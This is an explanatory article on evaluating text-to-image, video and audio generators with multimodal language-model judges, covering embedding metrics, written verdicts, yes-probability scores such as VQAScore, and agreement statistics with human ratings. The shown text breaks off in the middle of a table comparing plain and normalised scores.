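# Judging generated images, video and audio with multimodal language models, by written verdict or by yes/no probability

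## What does it mean for a model to judge generated media?

Text-to-image, text-to-video and text-to-audio generators turn a written description, the prompt, into an image, a video or a sound. People who build or compare these generators need to know how often the output matches the prompt, and other models now do much of that checking. A multimodal judge is a language model that takes images, video or audio as input and evaluates media that another model has generated. One way to get an assessment is to have the judge write a verdict, which can be a word, a multiple-choice option, a whole-number rating or a preference between two outputs. The other is to ask it a yes/no question and read the probability it assigns to "Yes" as the first token of its answer. This yes-probability can be used directly as the score.

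*Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation* (Lin, Pathak and colleagues, 2024) uses the prompt "the moon is over the cow" as an example. Suppose a generator returns a picture of a cow floating above the moon. The picture contains both things the prompt names, and only the relation between them is wrong. An evaluator can ask whether the picture matches the prompt, how well it matches on a scale from 1 to 5, or whether it matches better than another picture. The paper's human raters used a scale from 1 ("Does not match at all") to 5 ("Matches exactly"), with 2 for significant discrepancies and 3 for several minor ones. The picture's score depends on how much weight a rater gives to the word "over", and sensible people could differ by a point.

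All of these questions concern prompt alignment, which is how faithfully the output shows or contains what the prompt specifies. This is separate from how good the output looks or sounds. However well the floating cow is rendered, a smudged sketch with the moon on top would be better aligned. Quality has its own automatic measures, such as the Fréchet Inception Distance for images, which compares a batch of generated pictures with a batch of real ones without using the prompt. Cheng and Lerch (2026), in *Don't CLAP*, make the same distinction between audio quality and prompt faithfulness for music. Saxon, Jahara and colleagues (2024), in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?*, warn that human ratings of alignment tend to include judgements of quality and style as well.

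People are nevertheless the reference, because whether a picture shows what a sentence describes depends on how people read both. Asking them is slow and expensive. Lin and colleagues had three annotators rate the output of ten generators on 527 prompts, for a total of 15,810 ratings. In *Evaluating and Improving Compositional Text-to-Visual Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues later collected more than 80,000 ratings on 1,600 prompts. Each new generator's images need fresh ratings. Large sets of human labels can also be unreliable. Lin and colleagues checked 500 test samples by hand from Pick-a-Pic, a large collection of preferences from web users, and considered about half of the labels wrong.

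### Embedding similarity, the earlier substitute

Before multimodal language models were good enough, the usual stand-in for a human rater was CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million images and captions from the web. One network turns an image into a vector (an embedding), the other does the same for a text. Training pushes the two vectors of a true pair to point the same way and those of mismatched pairs to point apart. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, made a metric of this by taking the cosine of the angle between the image vector **v** and the caption vector **c**:

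CLIPScore = 2.5 × max(cos(**c**, **v**), 0)

The factor of 2.5 only stretches the scores to a range of about 0 to 1, since cosines in practice ran from about 0 to 0.4. Hessel and colleagues built the metric to grade captions for a given image, and researchers on image generation later used it to grade images for a given caption. It is appealing because it needs no human-written reference captions, processed about 4,000 pairs a minute on a single consumer graphics card, and agreed with human ratings of captions better than the reference-based metrics of the time. When Hessel and colleagues compared a true caption with one that had a single wrong noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" for "bicycle", the true one got the higher CLIPScore 87% of the time.

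CLAPScore applies the same idea to sound. It is the cosine similarity between an audio embedding and a text embedding from CLAP, the audio counterpart of CLIP. *AQAScore* (2026), a paper on scoring audio by question answering, treats CLAPScore as the standard similarity baseline. Some versions set negative values to zero.

The method fails when the moon and the cow are swapped, because the sentence still contains the same words. CLIP matches images to text much as if it had only a bag of words, a representation that records which words occur but not their order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave CLIP an image and two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP picked the correct caption close to 50% of the time, which is what guessing would give. It did little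 better, at 62%, when the swap exchanged the properties of two objects.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues explain this by how CLIP is trained. It learns to pick the right caption for an image out of a batch, and the other captions mostly describe unrelated scenes. A model can therefore find the caption that mentions a horse and grass without knowing that the horse is eating the grass. To check that this shortcut exists, they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard retrieval datasets, and most models lost very little accuracy. They call it a hypothesis that models learn the shortcut because of this training task.

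Later work found that CLIP's image and text embeddings each contain the pairing of colours and objects, and that the loss occurs when the two are compared by cosine similarity. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, trained linear classifiers on CLIP's embeddings of scenes with two coloured objects. The classifiers identified which object had which colour 96% of the time from the image embedding alone and every time from the text embedding, while guessing would be right 12% of the time. Yet on the same kind of scene, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped only 56% of the time.

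Results for music are similar, and perhaps worse. Cheng and Lerch took 400 recordings with two instruments each and swapped one property between the instruments in the caption, so that a distorted guitar over a clean piano became a clean guitar over a distorted piano. Four music-text models of the CLAP type preferred the true caption between 43% and 52% of the time on average. The swap moved the text embedding less than a harmless paraphrase did, and Cheng and Lerch conclude that the failure is already present in the text embedding. This may overstate the contrast with CLIP, because a small shift can still be detectable and they did not train classifiers to detect it.

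### How a multimodal language model answers

A multimodal language model processes text and media together, whereas CLIP compresses each into a single vector before comparing them. Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each represented by a vector. To let such a model take in an image, its builders add a vision encoder, which cuts the image into a grid of patches and produces vectors for them, and a small network that converts these into the format of word vectors. The image becomes a run of tokens in the same sequence as the question. Video can enter as a series of sampled frames, and sound goes through an audio encoder. The layers that follow process media and words together, so the model can relate "over" to the positions of the moon and the cow.

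At the end the model computes a number, a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

P(token) = exp(logit of that token) / sum of exp(logit) over all tokens

When asked whether the floating cow figure shows "the moon is over the cow", the model might assign a probability of 0.30 to "Yes", 0.65 to "No" and 0.05 to all other tokens combined. Decoding picks one token from this distribution. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token, here "No". Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to its probability, so it would give "Yes" in about three runs out of ten. For a longer answer, the model appends the chosen token to the sequence and computes a new distribution, repeating this until it produces an end marker. Decoding produces the textual verdict, while a yes-probability comes from the distribution before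 decoding. The model used for either method is called the backbone.

The abbreviation VQA has two meanings in this field. In research on images, it usually means visual question answering, the task of answering a question about an image, and many of the early judges were models trained for it. In research on video, it also means video quality assessment, which predicts how good a clip looks without comparing it to a prompt. The metric VQAScore is named after question answering. It is the probability that a model answers "yes" to a single question containing the whole prompt, rather than a written verdict.

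### Measuring agreement with people

To find out whether a judge is any good, researchers compare its scores with human ratings of the same outputs. Three sets of rated images recur:

- GenAI-Bench has 1,600 prompts from professional designers, with images and videos from several generators, rated from 1 to 5.
- TIFA160 has 160 prompts with five images each, rated on the same scale.
- RichHF-18K attaches a human misalignment score to each image, and its test split has 955 image-caption pairs.

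Pearson correlation measures how close the relation between scores and ratings is to a straight line. It is the covariance of the two divided by the product of their standard deviations, and runs from −1 to 1. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so it measures only how well the order agrees. Suppose people rated five images 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and a judge scored them 0.01, 0.02, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.95. Spearman is 1 because the order matches exactly, but Pearson is only 0.81 because the scores rise in a steep curve. Some researchers fit a curve to the scores before computing Pearson, as Ramos, Silva and colleagues (2026) do in *DEPICT*, and the resulting figures are not comparable with raw ones.

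The embedding metrics have low Spearman correlations with human ratings. Ramos and colleagues list CLIPScore at 0.17 on GenAI-Bench, 0.30 on TIFA160 and 0.06 on RichHF-18K. In *Human-CLAP*, Takano, Okamoto and colleagues (2025) compared CLAPScore with listeners' ratings from 0 to 10 on 2,405 audio-text pairs and found a correlation of 0.28 for each of two CLAP models. Fine-tuning one of the models on a small set of listeners' ratings raised its correlation to 0.46.

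Results from Saxon and colleagues point the other way. Because they distrusted correlations with ratings, they sorted images by the number of errors relative to the prompt and measured how well each metric recovered that order. CLIPScore averaged a Spearman correlation of 0.71, and the best of the metrics based on question answering averaged 0.80. On errors from ordinary generation runs, the gap shrank to 0.69 against 0.73. CLIPScore probably did well partly because a metric can detect some errors, such as a missing teddy bear in an image of "a Christmas tree with lights and a teddy bear", even if it treats the prompt as a bag of words. Saxon and colleagues also compared images only within each prompt, whereas Ramos and colleagues pooled all prompts, which requires a metric to score images of quite different scenes on a common scale.

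Human ratings on a five-point scale contain many ties, which correlations handle awkwardly. Kendall correlation, which counts pairs of items in the same order against pairs in the opposite order, gives no credit for recognising that two images are equally good. Pairwise accuracy gives that credit, because it is the share of pairs on which the judge and people agree that the first item is better, worse or equal. Suppose people rated three images 5, 3 and 3, and the judge scored them 0.90, 0.41 and 0.40. The judge is right about both pairs that include the first image but wrong about the pair that people tied, so its accuracy is two thirds. Finely graded scores almost never tie, so the method includes a calibration step that treats differences below a threshold as ties and chooses the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. With a threshold of 0.05, the judge in the example gets all three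 pairs right. 50% is not a natural floor for this metric, because a judge that gave every image the same score would still be right on every pair that people had tied.

When people have only marked each image as matching or not, the common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen matching image scores higher than a randomly chosen non-matching one. If two matching images score 0.9 and 0.4 and two non-matching ones score 0.6 and 0.1, three of the four comparisons are correct, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, 80% of the images scored 0.8 really match.

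Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels and subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person each answer "Yes" for 80 of 100 images, and they agree on 80 of the images. If each had said "Yes" at random 80% of the time, they would be expected to agree on 68, so kappa is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. Correcting for chance matters for any judge with a yes-bias, a tendency to answer "Yes" whatever the evidence. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it works with several raters and graded scales. Among the annotators of GenAI-Bench, alpha was 0.72 for images and 0.70 for videos, which Li and colleagues count as substantial agreement. The annotators still disagreed on some items, so the human reference is noisy too.

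### Winoground

One test needs no ratings. Thrush, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Winoground*, had experts assemble 400 examples, each made of two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A metric scores all four combinations. For the moon and the cow, the scores might be these:

| | "the moon is over the cow" | "the cow is over the moon" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture with the moon on top | 0.30 | 0.28 |
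| Picture with the cow on top | 0.33 | 0.35 |

An example earns a point on the text score if each picture scores higher with its own caption than with the other. This example earns the point because the right caption scores higher in both rows. The image score requires each caption to score higher with its own picture than with the other, which means comparing down the columns. In the first column the wrong picture scores higher, 0.33 to 0.30, so the example earns no point. The group score requires all four comparisons to be right, so it is also zero. A metric that scores one picture higher with both captions can pass the text test and fail the other two.

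Random scores would get 25% on text, 25% on image and 16.7% on the group score. The group figure is 16.7% because all four comparisons are right exactly when the two true pairings have the two highest scores, and any of six pairs is equally likely to have them. For the human baseline, Thrush and colleagues showed crowd workers one image and one caption at a time, asked whether they matched, and used the share of "yes" answers among at least ten people as the score. The human group score is 85.5%. In tests by Lin and colleagues, CLIPScore reached a group score of 7.8%, well below chance, while a yes-probability from their own backbone reached 46.0%. That backbone uses the same CLIP vision encoder as CLIPScore. The two methods don't receive identical input, since the language model gets a vector for each image patch and CLIPScore gets one for the whole image, but the result fits the finding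 that CLIP's image encoder captures more information than the cosine similarity uses.

Some Winoground examples also require common sense or knowledge of the world, as Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out, so a failure does not always come from word order. The benchmark is now much less difficult for models than it used to be. In 2026, Ramos and colleagues measured a group score of 75.5% using the yes-probability from Qwen3.5-27B, ten points below the crowd workers' score.

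## How do judges give verdicts in words or whole numbers, and where do these fail?

The simplest way to use a multimodal model as a judge is to show it the prompt and the picture and ask for a grade. This became practical in 2023 with GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks* (2023) tested two methods, both still in use: grading one output at a time and choosing the better of two (pairwise comparison). Both showed promising agreement with people on tasks ranging from captioning to turning one image into another. However, GPT-4V had trouble grading visual clarity and with complex reasoning about real scenes.

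### Direct rating

Ku, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *VIEScore*, worked out direct rating in more detail. Their judge has to write a rationale before it gives any numbers. It then gives sub-scores from 0 to 10 under two headings. Semantic consistency is how well the picture fits what the user asked for, which for a plain text prompt is the same as prompt alignment. Perceptual quality has one sub-score for naturalness (wrong shadows, lighting or sense of distance) and one for distortions, watermarks and scratches. The judge rates quality in a separate pass without the prompt, because Ku and colleagues worried that the prompt would confuse it. The overall score O combines the lowest consistency sub-score α with the lowest quality sub-score β:

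O = √(min(α₁, α₂, …) × min(β₁, β₂, …))

Suppose the judge gives the picture of a cow floating above the moon 3 for alignment, 9 for naturalness and 8 for lack of distortion. Using the lower of the two quality scores, the overall score is √(3 × 8), or about 4.9. Taking the minimum prevents good sub-scores from making up for a bad one under the same heading, but the formula still lets quality make up for alignment. A picture with 6 for alignment and 4 for quality also gets 4.9, so anyone interested only in prompt alignment should use the consistency score alone.

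On text-to-image generation, GPT-4o's consistency scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.50 with human ratings, the same as human raters had with each other. This match is less impressive than it looks because the raters had only three options (0, 0.5 and 1) and often disagreed. CLIPScore's correlation was slightly negative. Open models of the time did much worse than GPT-4o. LLaVA reached 0.18, and BLIP-2 answered in the correct format but gave every image a zero. Adding a worked example to the instructions, which often helps language models, reduced GPT-4o's correlation on perceptual quality from 0.25 to 0.03.

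### Questions generated from the prompt

A single grade does not show which part of the prompt the generator got wrong. Decomposed scoring splits the prompt into several small questions and combines the answers. The best-known early system is TIFA, which Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, built from three models. GPT-3 reads the prompt, lists its elements and writes two questions with expected answers for each element. One is a yes/no question whose answer should be "yes", and the other is multiple choice. UnifiedQA, a text-only question-answering model, then answers the same questions from the prompt, and TIFA drops any question on which it disagrees with GPT-3. Finally a visual question answering model, by default one named mPLUG, answers the remaining questions from the picture. The score is the share it gets right:

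TIFA = number of answers that match the expected ones / number of questions

One of Hu and colleagues' examples is the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean", for which GPT-3 wrote twelve questions. To see how the score comes about, suppose that the generator has drawn a dry dog standing on a beach beside the sea. Suppose also that the filter drops both copies of "What type of place is this?", since the prompt supports two different answers to it. If mPLUG makes no mistakes, the results are these:

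| Element | Yes/no question | Multiple-choice question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | Is this a dog? | What animal is in the picture? | 2 of 2 |
| ocean | Is there an ocean? | What type of place is this? (dropped) | 1 of 1 |
| wet | Is the dog wet? | Is the dog wet or dry? | 0 of 2 |
| beach | Is this a beach? | What type of place is this? (dropped) | 1 of 1 |
| standing | Is the dog standing? | What is the dog doing? | 2 of 2 |
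| next to | Is the dog next to the ocean? | Is the dog next to or in the ocean? | 2 of 2 |

The picture scores 8/10, or 0.8. These answers are hard, meaning each counts as right or wrong, while soft versions score each answer by its probability. If mPLUG wrongly answered "yes" to "Is the dog wet?", the score would rise to 0.9.

Hu and colleagues found a Spearman correlation of 0.60 between TIFA and human ratings on the 800 images of TIFA160, compared with 0.33 for CLIPScore. Some of this advantage probably comes from the rating guidelines, which told annotators to count the elements that were missing or misrepresented in the image and convert the count into a rating from 1 to 5. This is close to what TIFA does. mPLUG's answers were reasonably accurate for the time, agreeing with people's on 84.5% of a sample of questions. When mPLUG gave an unexpected answer, the image was at fault more than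 three-quarters of the time.

*Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that such questions often overlap or ask about two things at once. A "no" to "Is there a blue motorcycle?" may mean that there is no motorcycle or that it isn't blue. The paper also found that models contradict themselves, for example by answering that there is no motorcycle and then that the motorcycle is blue. Its method has a language model break the prompt into the smallest claims that can be true or false, write a yes/no question for each, and record which questions depend on which. If the answer to a question is "no", the method skips every question that depends on it.

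Lin and colleagues list three questions that this method generated for "the moon is over the cow": "Is there a moon?", "Is there a cow?" and "Is the moon over the cow?" For the floating cow, the correct answers are yes, yes and no, so the score is 2/3. For a picture with only a moon, the judge never gets the third question, so it cannot wrongly answer "yes" to it. Experts who checked the questions for 30 prompts found that 96.5% of the Davidsonian questions covered a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's. They also judged 97.5% to be free of duplication, compared with 65.4% for TIFA.

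### Judges in 2025 and 2026

The models in these systems are now several generations old, and their accuracy figures are mainly of historical interest. Newer judges still rate, compare and answer questions, but many check something narrower than whether the whole image matches the prompt. In *FineGRAIN*, Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues (2025) defined 27 specific ways in which a generated image can fail, such as showing the wrong number of objects, and tested whether vision-language models can spot them. For the prompt "Three dogs", *FineGRAIN* has the model answer "How many dogs are in this image?" The question doesn't reveal the expected number, so a model that tends to agree can't simply confirm it. The output is a pass/fail verdict, a raw score for ranking images and a written explanation. In one example, the judge failed an image of a welcome sign and explained that the generator had added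 the words "story" and "art" to the requested text.

Another current design is the rubric, a list of criteria that people write for each prompt. In *Modality Maturity Index*, Patel, Hupkes and Strader (2026) had annotators write criteria for 893 requests, with separate criteria for each type of output. One request is for a video clip and still images of crochet patterns, plus the pronunciation of "crochet". Its criteria include that the video shows more than one pattern and that the audio pronounces the word as "kroh-SHAY". The judge, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, grades one criterion at a time.

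To test the judge, Patel and colleagues had people mark 1,499 outputs as correct or incorrect without seeing the criteria. They counted the judge's verdict as "correct" only if it found that the output met every criterion. The judge and the people agreed on 70.8% of outputs, with the lowest agreement on images (66.5%) and the highest on video (74.4%). Scott's π, which uses the same formula as Cohen's kappa but calculates chance agreement from the two sets of labels pooled together, was 0.41 overall and 0.28 for images. The judge and the people each accepted between 50% and 60% of the outputs, so two graders guessing at those rates would agree about half the time.

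In a small sample of the remaining disagreements, Patel and colleagues found some plain errors by the judge, such as judging a 30-second audio clip to be 20 seconds long, and some cases where the criteria ruled out an acceptable way of answering the request. When the judge accepted an output that people rejected, the request was usually to edit an image or video, and the result had strayed from the original, even though the judge had the original available. Relaxing the rule that every criterion must be met raised agreement to 73.2% at best. The judge may also have favoured its own model family, Gemini, which produced more of the outputs than any other family.

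*The Image Reconstruction Game* (Hakimov, D'Agostini and colleagues, 2026) tested recent models on the older formats. One model describes a target picture and another draws it from the description, with corrections over several turns. The judges rated the drawing's similarity to the target from 0 to 10, and also chose between the first and last drawings. Because they compared two images rather than an image with a prompt, the results bear only indirectly on prompt alignment. The Pearson correlation with people's ratings was 0.56 for GPT-5.2, 0.51 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for Qwen3-VL-30B. When choosing between drawings, GPT-5.2 agreed with people 60.9% of the time (kappa 0.22), while Qwen3's agreement was close to chance.

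People found the task difficult too. The three annotators' ratings had an average correlation of 0.48 with each other, and their choices had an average kappa of 0.29, so no judge could have agreed with them very closely. All three models gave clearly higher ratings than people did, and Qwen3's were the highest. Accepting every image they rated 7 or above would therefore let through many that people would reject. GPT-5.2 wrote the descriptions for the drawings that people rated, which may have affected its judgements.

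### Few levels and many ties

When a judge rates two images separately, it often gives them the same number. *MJ-BENCH* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these ties affect accuracy. Each item in the benchmark has a prompt, a better image and a worse one, and human experts had confirmed the reason for the preference. The paper treats rating differences below a threshold as ties, and calculates accuracy once with ties counted as errors and once with ties left out.

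On prompt alignment, Prometheus-Vision-13B, an open model built to act as a judge, was right on 64.3% of pairs when ties were left out but 11.8% when they counted as errors. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that it tied the two images in more than four pairs out of five, and the estimate for LLaVA-1.5-13B is about the same. These estimates are rough because the published averages are not fully consistent: Qwen-VL-Chat's accuracy falls when ties are left out, which should be impossible. GPT-4o saw both images at once and chose between them, and its accuracy hardly changed with the treatment of ties (61.5% and 62.5%).

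Chen and colleagues tested whether a finer scale would help by trying four numerical ranges and two verbal scales on the alignment pairs. The five-step verbal scale ran from "Extremely Poor" to "Outstanding". The table gives accuracy in percent, with ties counted as errors, for four of the fifteen judges and the average of all fifteen.

| Scale | GPT-4o | Gemini Ultra | InternVL-Chat-V1.5 | LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | Average of 15 |
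|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 63.9 | 59.3 | 33.0 | 20.8 | 30.3 |
| 0–5 | 61.3 | 67.3 | 27.6 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| 0–10 | 61.5 | 67.2 | 75.8 | 31.3 | 37.6 |
| 0–100 | 62.8 | 60.1 | 35.3 | 29.3 | 32.3 |
| 5 verbal steps | 56.3 | 51.4 | 73.3 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| 10 verbal steps | 60.3 | 57.8 | 18.9 | 38.6 | 31.7 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that judges do best with a scale of 0–10 or five verbal steps, and that open models handle words better than numbers. The advantage of 0–10 depends heavily on InternVL-Chat-V1.5, whose accuracy rises from 27.6% on the 0–5 scale to 75.8% on 0–10. Without that model, average accuracy is 34.9% for 0–10, 32.6% for 0–5 and 32.9% for five verbal steps, so the choice of scale makes little difference on average. A scale of 0–100 was no better than 0–5, probably in part because judges keep giving the same few numbers and leave most of the extra levels unused.

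### Yes-bias

A yes/no verdict has only two levels, and many models are biased toward one of them. When Lin and colleagues put Davidsonian questions about Winoground images to LLaVA-1.5, then a widely used open model, it answered "Yes" to 80% of the questions whose correct answer was "No".

This makes bad generators look nearly as good as decent ones. Suppose that 60% of one generator's images match their prompts and 40% of another's do. A judge that accepts every matching image and 80% of the others would give the better generator a score of 92% and the worse one 88%. The ranking is still right, but the gap has shrunk from 20 points to 4, and with a few hundred images chance could easily reverse the ranking. The judge is even less useful for single images. If half of all images match, its "Yes" is correct only 56% of the time, little better than the 50% it would get by accepting everything.

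The 80% figure comes from one 2023 model on questions chosen to be difficult, so it doesn't necessarily apply to current judges. Hakimov and colleagues measured leniency in GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Qwen3, which suggests that the tendency persists in milder form. In Patel and colleagues' test, Gemini 3 Flash did not accept noticeably more outputs than people did, though an output was rejected if it failed even one criterion.

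### Order bias

Asking a judge to choose between two images avoids most ties, but the answer can depend on which image comes first. Chen and colleagues showed three open models the alignment pairs in both orders. InternVL-Chat-V1.5 was right on 75.8% of pairs when the better image came first and on 34.8% when it came second. Qwen-VL-Chat showed the opposite bias, scoring 31.1% and 73.0%. Each of these two models therefore got at least 41% of the pairs right in one order but wrong in the other. Idefics2-8B, the smallest of the three, scored 32.6% in both orders, so its accuracy was steadier but poor.

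InternVL-Chat-V1.5 reached 75.8% in the favourable order, which is also its figure for the 0–10 range in the comparison of scales, but it averages 55.3% over both orders. If one generator's output is always shown first, order bias alone could produce a clear winner. Showing every pair in both orders and counting a changed answer as a tie avoids this, but it requires twice as many judgements and brings back the ties that pairwise comparison was supposed to remove.

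### Leaning on the text

A judge always receives the prompt along with the image, and when the two don't match, the prompt is a false description of the image. This could bias the judge towards seeing what the prompt mentions. Lai and Huang (2026), in *Do Multimodal LLMs See Before They Read?*, studied this kind of influence on answers to general visual questions, not on the judging of generated media. They asked models about the unusual part of 499 images that defy common sense. With each image, they included a false sentence, written by Gemini, that described what one would normally expect to see.

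GPT-5.1 answered 26.3% of the questions correctly from the image alone but only 7.9% when the false sentence was included, even though it was instructed to prioritize the image. The other five models did not get worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 8.6% to 52.3%, perhaps because even a false sentence indicates which part of the image matters, or because the instructions differed between the two conditions. The source of the sentence also mattered, as GPT-5.1 was right 68% of the time on 100 of the images when GPT-4o wrote the false sentences. Models can therefore rely heavily on the text, but how much depends on the model and the wording. A judge's task is also different, since it has to decide whether the text is true and has no reason to treat it as information about the image.

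### Rounding away and not perceiving

Judges have most trouble with subtle mismatches, such as a wrong count, swapped colours, a reversed spatial relation or a small defect. Suppose a judge is asked whether a picture shows the moon over a cow, and it answers "Yes" both for a correct picture and for one with the cow over the moon. If its probabilities for "Yes" are 0.97 and 0.71 respectively, the model has detected a problem with the second picture, which the probability shows but the word "Yes" does not. If both probabilities are 0.97, the model has not detected the difference, so reading the probability does not help.

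The most direct evidence of rounding comes from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues. They asked one backbone the same question about every image and caption in Winoground, and scored the answers first by whether it wrote "Yes" and then by the probability of "Yes". The written answers got text, image and group scores of 15.3% each. The three are equal because ties count as wrong, so a yes/no judge gets a point on any of them only if it is right about all four combinations of image and caption. With probabilities, the group score was 46.0%.

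Some of those 31 extra points come from luck, because a probability almost never ties, so even a model that perceived nothing would get some examples right. Replacing the answers with random numbers in every example that the written verdicts failed would fix about one in six, or 14 points. More than half of the gain is therefore hard to explain by luck and must come from differences that the model detected but the written verdicts lost. In the other 54% of examples, the probabilities still put at least one of the four comparisons in the wrong order or tied it, so rounding accounts for a large share of this backbone's failures, but less than half.

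A model can miss a difference that its vision encoder captured. Lin and colleagues' backbone uses the same CLIP vision encoder as LLaVA-1.5 and was trained on the same kind of visual questions. It differs mainly in the language model that receives the encoder's output. With probability scoring, LLaVA-1.5 had a group score of 29.4% on Winoground examples that involve counting, compared with 54.9% for Lin and colleagues' backbone. On examples that involve comparison, the scores were 16.3% and 49.0%. The encoder's output must therefore have contained enough information to solve many of the examples that LLaVA-1.5 failed.

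Lai and Huang's experiment suggests that whether a model notices something in an image can also depend on the procedure. They first had GPT-5.1 describe the image, showing it the question but not the false sentence. In a second step, it answered using the description and the false sentence. Accuracy rose from 7.9% to 84.2%. When the model could see the false sentence while writing the description, accuracy was 63.7%, so working in two steps accounts for most of the improvement and hiding the text for the rest. GPT-5.1 could evidently make out the unusual feature in most of these images.

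The two-step procedure changes what the model computes, whereas reading a probability only changes how one reads the result, so this is not rounding in the same sense. If the false sentence has already made the model nearly certain of the wrong answer, the probability will be wrong too. Lai and Huang scored written answers, so their experiment doesn't show how much doubt remained in the probabilities. Hiding the text at first raised Gemini 2.5's accuracy from 81.8% to 86.4% but lowered Kimi-K2.5's from 64.0% to 58.8%.

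## How does a yes/no probability become a score, and what does it keep?

Reading a yes-probability takes no special training and no generated text, only access to the model's next-token probabilities. For the prompt "the moon is over the cow", the procedure is:

1. Put the prompt into a yes/no question, such as: Does this figure show "the moon is over the cow"? Please answer yes or no.
2. Give the model the image and the question, in the conversation format familiar from its training, and run it once.
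3. Read the probability of every token that could come first in the answer.
4. Add up the probabilities of the different spellings of "Yes" (capitalised, lower-case, with or without a leading space), and do the same for "No".
5. Return the total for "Yes", or a number calculated from both totals.

Suppose the model gives a probability of 0.27 to "Yes", 0.03 to "yes", 0.60 to "No", 0.05 to "no" and 0.05 to everything else for the picture of the floating cow. The total is 0.30 for yes and 0.65 for no, and the simplest version of the score is the yes total, 0.30.

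The fourth step is easy to get wrong, because many tokens in a vocabulary look like the start of an answer. In *Auditing the Judge*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) tested this step on language models that judged their own answers to maths problems, a task without images. A careless rule for finding "No" in the vocabulary of Google's Gemma 3 matched 765 tokens, including " not" and " November". Switching to exact matching changed the AUROC by at most about 0.001, presumably because the extra tokens get almost no probability at that position.

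Lin and colleagues score a fixed answer string, "Yes" followed by an end marker, instead of adding up probabilities. Their code multiplies the probability of each token given the ones before it. They report that the end marker makes very little difference. *More Than Meets the Eye* (2026) also uses the likelihood of the full string, which avoids assuming that "Yes" is a single token in every model's vocabulary. The conversation format can matter more. When Lin and colleagues left out the standard opening instructions, LLaVA-1.5 did worse, but their own backbone, CLIP-FlanT5, was unaffected.

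The larger obstacle is getting token probabilities at all. In *SAGE*, Kwon, DG and colleagues (2026) had models pick the image that shows the intended sense of a word, and read yes-probabilities from the open models. They could not get token probabilities for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 through their API setup, so they had those models write a score from 0 to 100 instead. Some commercial services return only the 20 most probable tokens, which is usually enough. When Gulati and Wunder applied that limit to their own data, AUROC changed by less than 0.0001, and "Yes" and "No" were both missing from the list for at most 7 of 4,883 answers.

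### From VQ2 to VQAScore

An early version of the method came in May 2023 from Yarom, Bitton and colleagues (2023), in *What You See is What You Read?* Their metric, VQ2, picks out phrases in the prompt that could be answers and has a language model write a question for each. A second language model tries to answer the question from the prompt alone, and VQ2 discards the pair if it fails. VQ2 then turns each remaining pair into a yes/no question. From "two girls are sitting on some grass" it gets the question "what are the girls sitting on?" and the answer "some grass", and asks the visual model whether that answer is true for that question in this image. The wording is clumsy, but it worked better than the other ways of checking an answer that Yarom and colleagues tried. The score is the average yes-probability over the M questions:

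VQ2 = (1/M) × [P("yes" | image, question 1) + … + P("yes" | image, question M)]

Unlike TIFA, VQ2 supplies the answer and reads how probable the model finds it, so it is decomposed scoring with soft answers.

In 2023, Yarom and colleagues also tried asking a single question, whether the image entails the whole description. They fine-tuned two models for this on 110,000 labelled image-text pairs and used the probability of "yes" relative to "no" as the score.

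VQAScore, which Lin and colleagues published in April 2024, does without both the splitting and the alignment training. It puts the whole prompt into the question in step 1 and uses a model trained for ordinary visual question answering:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, question containing the whole prompt)

### Plain scores, normalised scores and log-odds

VQAScore is a plain score, which takes the probability of "Yes" as it is. A normalised score divides it by the combined probability of both answers, and the log-odds are the logarithm of their ratio:

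- plain score = P(Yes)
- normalised score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))
- log-odds = ln(P(Yes) / P(No))

For the floating cow, these three values are 0.30, 0.32 and −0.77. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit and are zero when the two answers are equally probable. If each answer has only one spelling, the log-odds equal the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No", because the sum in the softmax formula cancels.

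The normalised score and the log-odds always put outputs in the same order, since one is an increasing function of the other:

normalised score = 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds))

Measures that depend only on order, such as Spearman correlation, AUROC or the choice of the best of ten images, are the same whether the score is the probability or its log-odds. Log-odds spread out the scores near 0 and 1. For example, raising the probability from 0.99 to 0.999 raises the log-odds from 4.6 to 6.9. Log-odds computed directly from the logits also preserve differences that are lost when a computer rounds probabilities to exactly 1.

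The choice between probability and log-odds matters once scores are averaged over several questions. Suppose one image gets 0.70 on each of two questions, and another gets 0.999 and 0.30. The average probability is higher for the first image, 0.70 to 0.65. The average log-odds are higher for the second, 3.03 to 0.85, because one extremely confident "Yes" outweighs a "No". For prompt alignment that is usually the wrong result, because the second image probably lacks something the prompt asked for.

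Plain and normalised scores can disagree even about single outputs. The plain score equals the normalised score multiplied by P(Yes) + P(No), so the two give the same order if that sum is about the same for every image. Here it isn't:

| | P(Yes) | P(No) | Other tokens | Plain | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
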